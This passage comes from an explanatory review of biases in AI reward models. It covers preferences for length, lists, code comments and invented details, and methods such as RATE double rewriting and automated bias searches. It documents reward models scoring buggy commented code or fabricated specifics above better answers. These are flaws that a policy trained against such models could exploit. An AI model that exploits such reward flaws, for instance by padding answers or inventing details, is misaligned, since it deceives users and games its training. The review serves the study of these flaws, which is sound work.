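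The researchers looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one answer was structured as a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. They suggest that the reward models turn slight imbalances like these into strong preferences. That is plausible for jargon, because knowledgeable answers tend to use technical terms, so the labels favour jargon slightly even though people reject it when nothing else differs. The preference for lists needs less explanation, since people also strongly preferred them on the test pairs. All four reward models trained on the same data, so the study can't show whether a different imbalance would have produced different preferences. Planting biased pairs, as Zhang and colleagues did with bold text, is a more direct test of cause.

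### What the base model contributes

If the two answers in a dataset's pairs never differ in some attribute, the labels contain no information about it, but the reward model will still score answers that have it. Developers almost always build reward models from existing language models, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that the starting model has a lasting effect on the reward model.

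In one study, researchers gave ten leading reward models prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in the vocabulary as the answer. They then compared the ranks of two groups of words from psychology, those about agency, such as "success" and "ability", and those about communion, such as "love" and "family". On 27 positive versions of the prompt, models built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than models built on Google's Gemma did. The pattern reversed on 27 negative versions, which asked for things like "the worst thing ever". One developer had trained a reward model on each base model with the same preference data. The Gemma version gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom".

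The same split appeared in the probabilities that the underlying language models gave to these words, including in versions that had only been pretrained. To see whether preference training removes it, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical data and settings. The gap narrowed during the first third of training, then levelled off. Training on more data made the final gap smaller, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to bring the two close together. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

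They trained only a small set of added weights, a common way to save computing power, which may preserve more of the starting model than full training would. Two reward models that another group trained on more than 630,000 pairs also showed a large gap, but that group used a method designed to preserve some of the starting model's abilities.

This evidence concerns values in one-word answers, and it doesn't show that a reward model inherits a preference for length or lists. One detail suggests that formatting habits could be inherited the same way. Among the tokens that most distinguish the small Gemma from the small Llama on the "greatest thing" prompt, the one most typical of Gemma was the pair of asterisks that begins bold text, rather than "Love". Inheritance might also help explain the gap on RM-Bench's hard pairs between the two Skywork reward models that shared their training data,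 but nobody has traced that gap to pretraining.

### Whose taste should one score represent?

Annotators within one dataset disagree too. Community Alignment records who rated what, so Movva and colleagues could estimate a separate preference for each annotator. Annotators disagreed more about paragraphs versus bulleted lists than about any other feature. Overall, they preferred lists by a wide margin, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

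*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 30 November 2026) studied this variation in 128,317 Arena comparisons from 2024 and 2025. It modelled each vote as depending on the answers' accuracy, their style and the models that wrote them, with preferences that vary across users and prompts. A language model scored accuracy from 0 to 10.

Accuracy mattered most to users. With everything else equal, the average user picks an answer scored 7 for accuracy over one scored 3 about 73% of the time. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins 60% of the time, or 66% on types of prompts where length is more welcome. Only 9% of users prefer shorter answers. Users disagree far more about tables. The average user picks the version with a table 54% of the time, but 42% of users prefer the version without one. Emojis put off 46% of users.

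By the same estimates, tentative wording only slightly lowers the chance that users prefer an answer, to about 47.5% against an otherwise identical one. Together, the estimates imply that the average user would pick a fully accurate but tentative answer over a plainly worded one scored 3 for accuracy about 77% of the time. On maths questions, the five reward models in the Stanford test of hedging more often preferred the plainly worded, less accurate answer. The comparison is loose because the prompts and hedges differ, but it suggests that those reward models penalise hedging more than ordinary users do.

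Fradkin and colleagues estimated the percentages of users with a statistical model rather than by following individuals. They treat every vote as independent and assume that most tastes follow a bell curve. They acknowledge that some of the apparent variation between users may come from the same person wanting different things on different days. The 18% from Community Alignment is more reliable in this respect because it is based on repeated ratings by the same people.

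A standard reward model cannot represent such differences between users, because it receives a prompt and an answer but no information about the user. If tables win 54% of votes, it learns a small preference for them, which best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning can then magnify. The 42% of users who dislike tables would get more of them than before, even though the reward model had learned the average taste correctly.

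The average preference can also differ from the majority's. If 70% of users pick tables 55% of the time, and the other 30%, who read on small screens, pick them only 10% of the time, tables win 41.5% of all votes. The reward model then learns to score tables lower, although most users slightly prefer them. A researcher will find a bias against tables when comparing this reward model with what most users prefer, but not when comparing it with the pooled votes.

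Knowing a user's tastes could help a good deal in choosing answers, at least in simulation. Fradkin and colleagues had ten language models answer the same prompts and chose among the answers using the estimated preferences. Answers chosen for the average user beat those from the best single model 54% of the time, and answers chosen for each user's own tastes beat them 65% of the time. The simulation assumes that those tastes are already known, and the researchers used the same statistical model to choose the answers and to determine which ones won. In a test on real annotators, Movva and colleagues adjusted only the preference for paragraphs or lists, using up to 16 conversations per person. Their measure of how well they could predict each person's other choices rose by at most 1.1%.

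## Is the model rewarding the style or the content?

When a reward model gives higher scores to longer or better formatted answers, it may be rewarding their style or the fuller content that often comes with it. Researchers can separate the two fairly well when they can change an attribute on its own, such as the comments in computer code. They can't yet do this for length in ordinary prose, because making an answer much longer almost always adds content or repetition.

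### How a simple comparison goes wrong

*RATE*, a University of Chicago paper, uses film reviews to show the weakness of the naive estimator, which is the mean score of texts with an attribute minus the mean score of texts without it. Suppose a reward model's scores don't depend on whether a review is positive or negative. It gives −5.6 to any clean review and −7.6 to any review full of typos. If 20% of the positive reviews and 80% of the negative ones are full of typos, the positive reviews average −6.0 and the negative ones −7.2. The naive estimate is that positive sentiment adds 1.2 points, when it adds nothing. Collecting more reviews would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

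This is called confounding. A second feature varies along with the one under study, so the comparison mixes their effects. Confounding can also hide a real preference. If the positive reviews had more typos, a reward model that gives higher scores for positive sentiment might score positive and negative reviews about the same.

Typos are a convenient confounder because anyone can correct them. The useful content that often comes with length is much harder to hold fixed.

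### What longer answers add

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to split the effect of length into parts. They assume that the quality a judge sees in an answer is proportional to a sum:

desirability + information mass.

Desirability covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and by definition doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy, which is roughly how much the answer contains that the prompt doesn't already determine.

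One study tried to separate the effects of style and content in an LLM judge, not a reward model. GPT-4 compared new answers to 805 AlpacaEval requests with its own standard answers, so a win rate of 50% would mean no difference. When each new answer was just three copies of the standard one, which tripled the length without adding information, the win rate fell below 50%. Any preference GPT-4 may have for length alone was too weak to outweigh the oddity of the repetition. Answers padded with broad, unrelated details also lost to the standard ones.

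The researchers then asked for answers in five length ranges. The standard answers averaged 364 words.

| Requested length in words | Mean length | Information measure | Win rate against standard answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

The win rate rises with the information measure until the last row, where it falls. Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to very long answers becoming less desirable, for instance because they are less consistent. That is plausible, but it conflicts with their definition of desirability as independent of length. The information measure also doesn't distinguish useful details from useless ones, since answers padded with unrelated details scored about as high as ordinary answers. The split helps describe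 the problem, but it can't show how much of a preference for length is deserved.

Hu and colleagues also had ten reward models score concise, ordinary and detailed answers from GPT-4. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest. The researchers present this as length bias, but by their own explanation of GPT-4's choices, it could equally reflect a preference for information. People ranked the three kinds of answer in the same order, so the order alone is not evidence of bias if human choices are the standard. In a study with 25 raters, detailed answers beat ordinary ones 61.6% of the time, while concise answers did so only 10.8% of the time.

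Another way to deal with length is to compare only answers of similar length. When the researchers replaced the standard answers with ones that matched each new answer's length, the detailed answers' win rate fell from 65.8% to 55.4% with GPT-4 as the judge, and from 61.6% to 56.0% with people. Matching makes comparisons between language models fairer, but it doesn't show whether the longer answers' extra wins were justified, because a matched answer has just as much room for useful detail.

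### Adjusting the score for style

Computer code allows a cleaner test, because researchers can check an answer by running it and can add comments without changing what it does. Weon and Kang (2026), in *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, took correct solutions to short Python problems and made a buggy copy of each by changing one operator or number. They then added comments and a docstring (a description in quotation marks at the top of a function) to both the correct and buggy versions. They ran every version to confirm that these additions hadn't changed which ones passed the problem's tests.

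One problem asks for the cubes of the numbers in a list. The reward model gave −0.984 to the correct solution and −1.131 to a buggy one that raises the numbers to the fourth power. With notes added, the buggy solution scored −0.955, higher than the correct solution without notes.

The audit tested two DeBERTa reward models from the OpenAssistant project on 146 problems from HumanEval and 353 from MBPP. The last two columns of the table show how often each model scored the commented buggy solution higher than the terse correct one, before and after an adjustment for style.

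| Reward model and problems | Points added by comments, correct code | Points added by correctness, terse code | Prefers commented bug, before | Prefers commented bug, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, HumanEval | +1.24 | +0.04 | 98.6% | 53.4% |
| Smaller model, MBPP | +0.08 | +0.16 | 49.3% | 41.4% |
| Larger model, MBPP | −0.34 | +0.24 | 31.7% | 43.1% |

The 98.6% result is a severe failure, but it comes from one small reward model on one set of problems. On MBPP the same model performed at chance, and the larger model scored commented programs lower. The standard is also narrow. Comments help people maintain code, so a reward model may have good reason to favour them in general, though not when the commented program doesn't work.

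To adjust for style, Weon and Kang fitted a regression that predicts the score from style alone, then subtracted the prediction:

adjusted score = score − score predicted from style.

The regression used nine measurements of style, including the number of characters and comments and whether there is a docstring. It was fitted on four fifths of the problems and applied to the remaining fifth, and this was repeated until every problem had an adjusted score.

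On HumanEval, the adjustment cut the effect of comments from 1.24 points to 0.08. The smaller model's choices were then close to chance, because its score had barely depended on correctness. Removing a preference for comments doesn't make a reward model better at recognising bugs. For the larger model, the adjustment increased the errors in the table. That model had given commented code lower scores, which had helped it reject buggy solutions because of their comments rather than their bugs. On the opposite pairs, where the correct solution had the comments, the adjustment raised its accuracy from 46.2% to 62.0%.

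### Why adjusting for length alone failed

Many corrections adjust only for length. Weon and Kang tried such a correction with the smaller model on MBPP and added another version of each solution with a single bare comment line. The model penalised the bare comment but rewarded the fuller notes with a docstring. The table shows the effect of each on correct code. A good correction would bring both effects close to zero.

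| Correction | Effect of bare comment | Effect of docstring and comments |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.227 | +0.083 |
| Length, straight line | −0.170 | +0.620 |
| Length, smooth curve | −0.079 | +0.477 |
| Length, decision trees | −0.128 | +0.334 |
| Nine style measurements | −0.018 | −0.035 |

A correction based only on length must treat a bare comment and a docstring of the same size identically, but this reward model responds to them in opposite ways. More flexible formulas do less damage than the straight line but have the same limitation. The nine measurements work better because they record docstrings and comments separately.

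The straight-line length correction made the docstring effect more than seven times as large. Weon and Kang attribute this to fitting a single slope to edits with opposite effects. Differences between problems must also contribute. The correction could have raised the scores of longer versions only if longer code scored lower across the dataset, yet within each problem the longest version had the highest average score. Problems that call for longer solutions must therefore have had lower scores, and the correction treated that difference as an effect of length, as pooled correlations also do.

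Adjusting for the nine measurements also failed when the style of commenting changed. Weon and Kang wrote a second set of notes with almost the same measurements as the first, with an average of 466 characters per solution instead of 474, the same number of lines, and again two comments and a docstring. The first set had raised the score of correct code by 0.083, but the second lowered it by 0.159. The adjustment fitted to the first set turned that drop into a gain of 0.195. A third set had a docstring and blank lines but no comments, and the same adjustment increased its penalty from 0.340 to 0.695. An adjustment can correct only for measured features, and these nine evidently missed whatever the reward model was responding to.

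### When style and quality go together

Statistical adjustment has a deeper problem when better answers also tend to have more of the style. Weon and Kang show this with a simulated score that has no style bias at all:

score = quality + noise.

Suppose style and quality have a correlation of 0.8, and each has a standard deviation of 1. A regression of the score on style gives a slope of 0.8 because stylish answers really are better. Subtracting 0.8 × style from the score therefore also removes 64% of the variation in quality. A randomly chosen good answer scores above a randomly chosen bad one 97.3% of the time before the adjustment, but only 74.8% of the time afterwards. The adjusted score no longer correlates with style, so a researcher who checked only that correlation would think the correction had worked.

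If the score does contain a style bias, whether the adjustment helps or harms depends on how closely style and quality are correlated. In a version where style counts for 1.2 times as much as quality, it helps when the correlation is below about 0.49 and harms above that. In a test on real code, Weon and Kang chose a sample in which correct solutions always had comments and buggy ones never did. Adjusting the scores of three LLM judges that had all been good at spotting bugs lowered their success rate by 27 to 33 percentage points.

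Telling whether a reward model rewards style or content requires knowing how style correlates with true quality, and nobody can compute that correlation from the scores. A developer who subtracts the whole length trend from a reward model in effect assumes that longer answers are no better on average. Human ratings of GPT-4's concise and detailed answers suggest that this assumption is often false.

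### What one rewrite changes

Counterfactual pairs compare two versions of the same answer instead of two different answers. If the versions differ only in the attribute being studied, such as length, the average difference between their scores is the attribute's average treatment effect. The Chicago group used GPT-4o to write the second version, with instructions such as "Adjust this answer so it's longer, but change *nothing* else."

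GPT-4o still made other changes, such as correcting spelling, adding capital letters and smoothing clumsy sentences. In one dialogue, a user mentioned a "task rabbit", and the assistant said it didn't understand and asked what the user meant. When asked for a more positive version, GPT-4o replaced the question with an explanation of the company Task Rabbit. The score rose from 0.077 to 0.108, and an estimate based on this single rewrite would attribute the whole gain to positive sentiment.

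The paper's own worked example uses an attribute that no sensible reward model should care about: whether a film review starts with a vowel. The original review begins "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scores −7.6. Asked to make it start with a consonant, GPT-4o dropped the "It" and also corrected the typos, and the new version scored −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate for starting with a vowel is therefore

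−7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0.

The reward model seems to dislike vowels, when it really dislikes typos.

### Rewriting twice

The group's solution is to rewrite the rewrite. Asked to make the corrected review start with a vowel again, GPT-4o put the "It" back and left the spelling correct. This version also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives

−5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

Both versions have passed through GPT-4o, so both have correct spelling, and only the attribute differs. The full procedure, called RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator), has five steps:

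1. Label each answer as having the attribute or lacking it.
2. Have the rewriter switch the attribute and change nothing else.
3. Have the rewriter switch the attribute back in the new version.
4. Score both rewrites, and subtract the score of the one without the attribute from the score of the one with it.
5. Average the differences over all the answers.

For an answer y that has the attribute, the difference is

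score(add(remove(y))) − score(remove(y)),

and for an answer that lacks it,

score(add(y)) − score(remove(add(y))).

The score of the original answer plays no part in either. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost the group about $60.

In the Task Rabbit example, the second rewrite made the tone less positive but kept the explanation, and it scored 0.094. The two rewrites' scores differ by 0.014, less than half the 0.031 estimated from one rewrite. Both rewrites include the explanation, so it can't account for the 0.014 difference.

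The group proves that RATE gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's unwanted changes don't depend on which way it is switching the attribute. GPT-4o shouldn't, for example, correct more typos when it makes a review positive than when it makes one negative. The second is that these changes have an additive effect on the score:

score = effect of the attribute and unchanged features + effect of the unwanted changes.

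Subtracting one rewrite's score from the other's gives the effect of the attribute, plus the difference between the effects of the two rewrites' unwanted changes. If both sets of changes come from the same distribution, that difference averages to zero. The rewriter can make different changes each time, as long as neither direction systematically produces better ones.

Wang and colleagues also compare two rewrites, but they make both directly from the original answer, one with the attribute and one without. If the original already has the attribute, the rewriter may barely change the version that keeps it while tidying the version that removes it. Some of the error from single rewriting can therefore remain, even with several rewriters.

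### Adding an attribute and removing it

RATE gives separate estimates for answers that already have the attribute and for answers that don't. The first estimate measures how much removing the attribute lowers the reward, and the second measures how much adding it raises the reward. The Chicago group found that the two can differ substantially, and suggested choosing the one that suits the question.

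Suppose 80 of 100 answers contain a list, mostly because they are instructions, and removing the list lowers their scores by 1 point on average. The other 20 are mostly personal letters, where adding a list lowers the score by 0.5. The overall effect of lists is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.7.

A researcher who reported only the 0.7 would conclude that the reward model favours lists, although adding a list to an answer without one lowers its score. Predicting whether training will spread lists to new kinds of answer requires measuring the effect of adding them. Zhang and colleagues tested bold text, lists and emojis only by removing them from answers that already had them, so a strong preference in those tests doesn't show what would happen if a policy began to use these formats elsewhere.

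RATE's estimate of the effect of removing a feature, such as a list, also depends on how well the rewriter can restore it. RATE compares an answer without its list to a version where GPT-4o has added a new list, which may be worse than the original.

### Tests with known effects

Nobody knows the true effect of length or sentiment on a real reward model, so the group built tests in which the right answer was clear in advance. In one, they added typos to film reviews that started with a vowel, left the others clean, and scored them all with FsfairX. Starting with a vowel should have almost no effect on the score, regardless of the number of typos. As the typos increased, the naive and single-rewrite estimates fell further below zero, while RATE's stayed close to zero.

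GPT-4o didn't have to correct every typo for this to work. In one review, it corrected the opening sentence but left the rest garbled, with phrases such as "aMny ealry reviewers". The second rewrite left those phrases garbled too, so the remaining typos also didn't affect the comparison between the two rewrites. ArmoRM scored the original 0.052 and the two rewrites 0.0618 and 0.0620.

In another test, the group replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, which estimates how positive a review is, so length should make little difference to its output. They assembled 11 sets of about 9,000 reviews. The share of positive reviews that were long ranged from half in the first set to all in the last. The naive estimate of length's effect rose steeply as length and positive sentiment became more closely linked. The single-rewrite estimate was near zero but drifted downwards, and RATE's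 stayed near zero throughout.

The last test measured how helpfulness affected ArmoRM's scores as the group strengthened the correlation between helpfulness and complexity in the data. The true effect was unknown, but it shouldn't have changed with the choice of data. RATE's estimate stayed nearly constant, while the naive estimate grew. RATE's estimate isn't necessarily accurate, since it could be wrong by the same amount every time.

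These experiments are good evidence that RATE removes confounding that comes from the dataset, but weaker evidence about length. A review can start with a different letter and keep all its content, and a sentiment classifier isn't trained to reward the extra facts in a longer text. None of the tests with a known effect combined an attribute that adds useful content, as length can, with a model that scores that content higher.

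### Where double rewriting can fail

The additive assumption can fail even if the rewriter is perfectly consistent. In Weon and Kang's audit, correctness added 0.158 points to terse code but only 0.087 to commented code, so the effects of style and content were not additive. If a rewriter always added comments when it changed a program from buggy to correct or back, both rewrites would have comments, and the unwanted change wouldn't depend on direction. RATE's estimate would still be 0.087, though the effect in the original terse code was 0.158. Its estimates describe text in the rewriter's style, and the same attribute may matter more or less in other text.

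The assumption about direction fails when the first rewrite removes something that the second can't restore. One HelpSteer answer listed five hit songs from the early 2000s and scored 0.102. GPT-4o was asked to make it less helpful and wrote one sentence introducing a list but named no songs, which scored 0.059. It was then asked to make that version more helpful and wrote a friendlier introduction, still without songs, which scored 0.068. RATE's estimate of the effect of helpfulness for this answer is 0.009, compared with 0.043 from the single rewrite. The smaller estimate is more misleading here because the songs made the answer helpful.

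An attribute such as sentiment may also not apply to some answers. In one example, an assistant asked whether the user wanted to fold clothes to the same size or into perfect squares, which has no particular sentiment. After two rewrites, the question included the phrase "annoyingly the same size". The group looks for such cases by hand and avoids datasets where they are common.

They also suggest checking whether switching the attribute twice restores the original distribution of scores, as it would if the rewriter changed nothing else. It did not for dialogue answers rewritten for sentiment, so GPT-4o was clearly changing other things that affected ArmoRM's scores. This check can show that a single rewrite is unreliable, but not whether the unwanted changes are the same in both directions, as RATE requires.

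### Why length is the hardest case

A rewriter can hardly lengthen an answer without changing anything else. It can add facts, explain the existing ones more fully, repeat them or use wordier phrases. When it shortens an answer, it has to leave something out. Lengthening and shortening cause different changes, so RATE's second rewrite doesn't cancel them. RATE can remove the effect of corrected spelling from a comparison of long and short answers, but not the effect of the long answers' content.

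The group published the scores of eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The longer version scored higher in all eight cases with one rewrite, but in only five with two rewrites, and the average gain across all eight fell from 0.019 to 0.002. Eight answers are too few for a reliable estimate, but many of the originals were untidy posts, one without capital letters, and tidying them probably accounts for much of the difference between the two results.

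The second rewrite can introduce an error of its own, as it did with another ELI5 answer, about why people shake their limbs after stretching. The original contained a leftover placeholder where a link had been. GPT-4o kept the placeholder when it lengthened the answer but dropped it when it shortened that version. The original scored 0.113, the longer version 0.127 and the final short one 0.138. The estimated effect of length is therefore a gain of 0.013 points if the longer version is compared with the original, but a loss of 0.011 if it is compared with the final version. The final version may have scored higher because it was shorter, because it was tidier or because it no longer had the placeholder.

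RATE found much smaller effects of length than the naive comparison did, so the Chicago group suggests that length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. Their results support a narrower claim, that simple comparisons of long and short answers exaggerate the bias. Those comparisons mix different prompts as well as different content, but these flaws can't explain why reward models in 2023 gave higher scores to longer answers to the same prompt, or why the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose padded answers much more often than people did.

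The distinction also affects how well a correction seems to work. The extra training that turned FsfairX into OffsetBias was partly meant to remove a length bias. RATE suggests that the improvement was smaller than the naive comparison implies, and that the training may have made the model penalise complexity.

Researchers can make the question answerable by specifying what kind of text makes a response longer. A test might add repetition, as Hu and colleagues did, or explanation that leaves the answer correct, as in the maths test from *One Bias After Another*. A reward model could be right to penalise the repetition but wrong to penalise the explanation so heavily that an incorrect answer scores higher. A single number for "the effect of length" averages these cases together, weighted by how often the rewriter happened to add each kind of text.

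## Can a study find a bias it did not set out to test?

Yes, but every search method can find only certain kinds of bias. The most open-ended search so far found that a leading reward model favours triple spaces between words, a preference few people would have thought to test for. The same search could hardly have found a length bias, because its rewriters had to keep each answer at about its original length.

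### What a fixed list leaves out

Most studies start with a list of attributes. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, used 15 attributes, including assertiveness, clarity, correctness, harmlessness and verbosity. They took some from earlier work and asked language models for others. For each attribute, GPT-4o rewrote the higher-scoring of two answers to make it worse and the lower-scoring one to make it better. The researchers then counted how often the reward model's preference flipped.

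A test that uses a set list of attributes can still produce surprising results. A DeBERTa reward model gave a higher score to an answer that avoided a question about betting on dog fights after GPT-4o made the answer disrespectful to the user. But the list doesn't include bold text, bullet points or spacing, so the results provide no evidence about whether those attributes affect scores. Jiang and colleagues call their list a general starting point for simple conversations.

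Researchers also tend to reuse each other's lists of biases. Shinoda and colleagues chose their five style biases largely because earlier work had found models exploiting them. More studies therefore add evidence about the same few attributes and leave biases outside those lists untested.

### Searching with a language model

Wang and colleagues built a search that starts from scored answers instead of a list. They ran it on Skywork-Llama-8B, which they call Skywork-V2-8B, for 20 topics, such as workplace emails, dreams and conspiracy theories. For each topic, it works as follows:

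1. Six open language models answer prompts on the topic, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. Another language model sees several answers to the same prompt, sorted by score, and proposes attributes that the high-scoring ones tend to share.
3. A rewriter produces counterfactual pairs for each attribute. The reward model scores both versions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 picks the better one.
4. The search keeps the attributes that the reward model likes and Claude dislikes.
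5. A language model proposes four variations on each survivor, and the search tests these too. There are five rounds of testing in all.

In step 2, the researchers don't mention reward model biases to the language model, because it might then just list the ones it had read about. They also reverse the scores, so that the language model looks for what apparently bad answers have in common.

The two measures are the average number of points an attribute adds to the score and the share of pairs in which Claude prefers the version with the attribute, counting ties as half. An attribute is a bias only if it adds more than 0 points and Claude prefers it less than 50% of the time. Because an attribute can do well on one measure and badly on the other, the search favours attributes that no other attribute beats on both. Suppose one attribute adds 2 points and Claude prefers it 40% of the time, while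 another adds 1 point and Claude prefers it 5% of the time. The search favours both over a third attribute that adds 0.8 points and that Claude prefers 45% of the time, because the third adds fewer points than either and Claude prefers it more often.

The researchers tried about 320 attributes per topic, so some would look like biases by chance. To check for this, they retested the shortlisted attributes on new prompts with rewriters from three companies. An attribute had to be statistically significant on both measures after a Bonferroni correction, which makes the test stricter as the number of attributes grows. After they removed duplicates and checked the list by hand, 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics remained.

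The final test used another unseen set of prompts. For each measure and each of the three rewriters, the researchers calculated a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least that strong if the attribute had no effect. For each measure, they took the median of the three p-values, doubled it and multiplied it by 17. The result had to be below 0.01, so at least two rewriters needed p-values below about 0.0003.

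### What the search found

Ten of the 17 candidates were significant for both the reward model and Claude. The ranges in the table cover the three rewriters.

| Topic | Attribute | Points added to the score | Claude prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | Suggests a mental health professional if the topic causes distress | 2.46 to 3.20 | 17–26% |
| Conspiracy theories | Encourages the user to gather evidence | −0.17 to 2.08 | 11–55% |
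| Conspiracy theories | Praises the user's vigilance as responsible scepticism | 0.24 to 1.05 | 9–36% |
| The AI's consciousness | Explains technical terms in brackets | 1.47 to 2.16 | 26–39% |
| The AI's consciousness | Claims to learn continuously | 0.57 to 0.95 | 11–12% |
| Political opinions | Opens by declaring itself objective | 1.16 to 1.33 | 36–41% |
| Political opinions | Has triple spaces between words | 1.00 to 1.27 | 2% |
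| Made-up events | Quotes a named official without a source | 1.10 to 1.29 | 8–18% |
| Unethical requests | Lists steps for reporting the behaviour | 0.58 to 2.07 | 12–33% |
| Unethical requests | Describes mistakes that get people caught | 0.12 to 1.87 | 21–57% |

Two of the ten, the advice to gather evidence and the description of common mistakes, are less well supported than the others. The test requires two rewriters to agree about the reward model and two to agree about Claude, but they can be different pairs. For these two, only GPT-5 mini's versions clearly show both preferences.

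The search reached triple spaces partly by chance. One of the sampled answers contained a typo, so the language model proposed spelling and typing errors as an attribute. The reward model penalized these errors, but Claude penalized them so heavily that the search kept the attribute. Variations on it led to repeated words, then extra spacing and finally triple spaces. The reward model's preference for triple spaces isn't universal, since they lowered the average score on 7 of the 20 topics.

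The unsourced quotations led the researchers to a broader problem, so they wrote their own attribute, which asks for specific but false details about a fictitious event. Adding such details raised the score by 2.52 points on average, while Claude preferred the version with them only 15.6% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 2.52-point gap means a 93% chance that a person would prefer the version with the invented details. The search found the quotations, but people had to see what they had in common with other kinds of fabrication.

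Some descriptions in the table may be narrower than the preference behind them. In several published examples, the original answer is a bare refusal such as "I can't help with that," and the rewritten version adds a sentence about seeking professional support. The reward model may favour almost any relevant addition to a bare refusal, whether or not it concerns mental health. Adding a different sentence of the same length instead would help settle this. The finding about triple spaces doesn't have this problem, because the words stay the same.

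### What the search misses

To see what the search might overlook, Wang and colleagues planted biases in a reward model. They used affirmative openings, section headers and lists, three attributes that a program can detect. They added a fixed bonus to the score of any answer with the attribute, along with random noise to stand in for everything else that affects scores. As the judge, they used the same reward model with the bonus turned into a penalty. They checked whether the language model in step 2 proposed the planted attribute.

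The language model often found the attribute that earned the bonus, even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. How common the attribute was mattered more. The model did best when many answers had the attribute and many didn't, and it tended to miss attributes that were very rare or nearly universal. Later rounds can partly make up for this, since a bias involving triple spaces was found even though none of the sampled answers had them.

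The researchers conclude that they probably haven't missed any obvious and pervasive biases. The test gives limited support for this conclusion. Each detection rate comes from ten trials, so an observed rate of 50% would be compatible with a true rate from 24% to 76%. The planted attributes are also easy to name. A preference for answers that ignore one of the user's conditions without saying so might be just as common and much harder to spot in a handful of samples.

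The search also excludes some biases by design. It discourages proposals that would require major changes to an answer, and the rewriters must preserve the answer's approximate length, style and tone. These restrictions make the pairs cleaner, but they mostly prevent the search from finding biases involving length or a generally flattering manner.

The search also misses faults that Claude shares with the reward model. Readers can use the published examples to check whether the rewritten answers are worse, but the examples cover only the attributes that the search kept, not those that Claude wrongly approved. Using Claude was the main expense, so the researchers limited the work to one family of reward models. They wrote the topics themselves and had language models write the prompts, which may differ from what real users ask.

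It is also unclear how much the repeated rounds help. With the same number of attributes tried, five rounds did better than three, and three better than one, but the researchers ran each version only once.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Another approach tests every possible single-token answer, so it needs neither a list nor a sample. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced the "greatest thing ever" test, in which a reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as an answer. They ran it on ten reward models. Those built on Llama 3 each scored about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Gemma each scored about 256,000.

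The study found preferences that few people would have thought to test for. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones in eight of the ten reward models, and in five after adjusting for how positive the words are. Some models gave words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals", some of the lowest scores in the vocabulary. The researchers suggest that such words appear mostly in rejected answers in the training data, so the reward models learn to penalise the words themselves.

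They also compared the reward models with EloEverything, a website where people vote on which of two things ranks higher. Its users placed "Black people" around 200th among more than 7,000 entries, while the reward models ranked the term 6,591st on average. The site's users aren't a representative sample, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

One-word answers can't reveal a preference for length or layout, and three-word answers are too numerous to test exhaustively. For longer answers, the researchers used an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. They had not designed it to look for formatting, but for a small Gemma-based reward model it produced "LIFE" and "LOVE" with the asterisks used for bold text. These scored above 9, compared with about 4.6 for the best single token. Many of the other results were ungrammatical strings that a policy would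 be unlikely to write, and the researchers say they don't know how such preferences would affect training.

The exhaustive search also showed the split between "love" and "freedom" that Christian and colleagues later traced to pretraining. In that later work, the ten highest-scoring words for the Gemma-based models included, on average, five about relationships and none about individual achievement. For the Llama-based models, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3.

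### Looking inside the reward model

Researchers can also examine a reward model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading an answer. A sparse autoencoder, the tool that Movva and colleagues applied to preference data, can rewrite a list of activations h as a longer list of features f, most of which are zero. It learns to do this by minimising

(error in rebuilding h from f)² + λ × (total size of the features),

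where λ sets how strongly it favours using few features. Ideally each feature stands for something recognisable, such as an apology or a bulleted list, and researchers can see which features raise the score. In principle this could expose a bias that nobody had thought of.

Researchers have mostly used the method for biases they already had in mind. *SteerRM* (2026) starts with pairs of answers that differ in a chosen format, finds the features that respond to the difference and suppresses them. Liu and colleagues likewise use differences in word count to train one internal dimension to represent length. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model, so each score can be traced to a small number of features, but people still have to work out what those features mean and which are faults.

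*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) comes closer to an open search because it detects unreliable preferences from a pattern across the features, but the pattern alone doesn't describe a bias. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) doubted that their sparse autoencoder method could find unwanted features across a large dataset without guidance, since it had missed some features that affect the reward. They also weren't sure that it improved on simply looking at what the model scores highly. Wang and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders first and had less success with them than with their language-model search, though they still consider the approach viable.

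### Training a model to explain the scores

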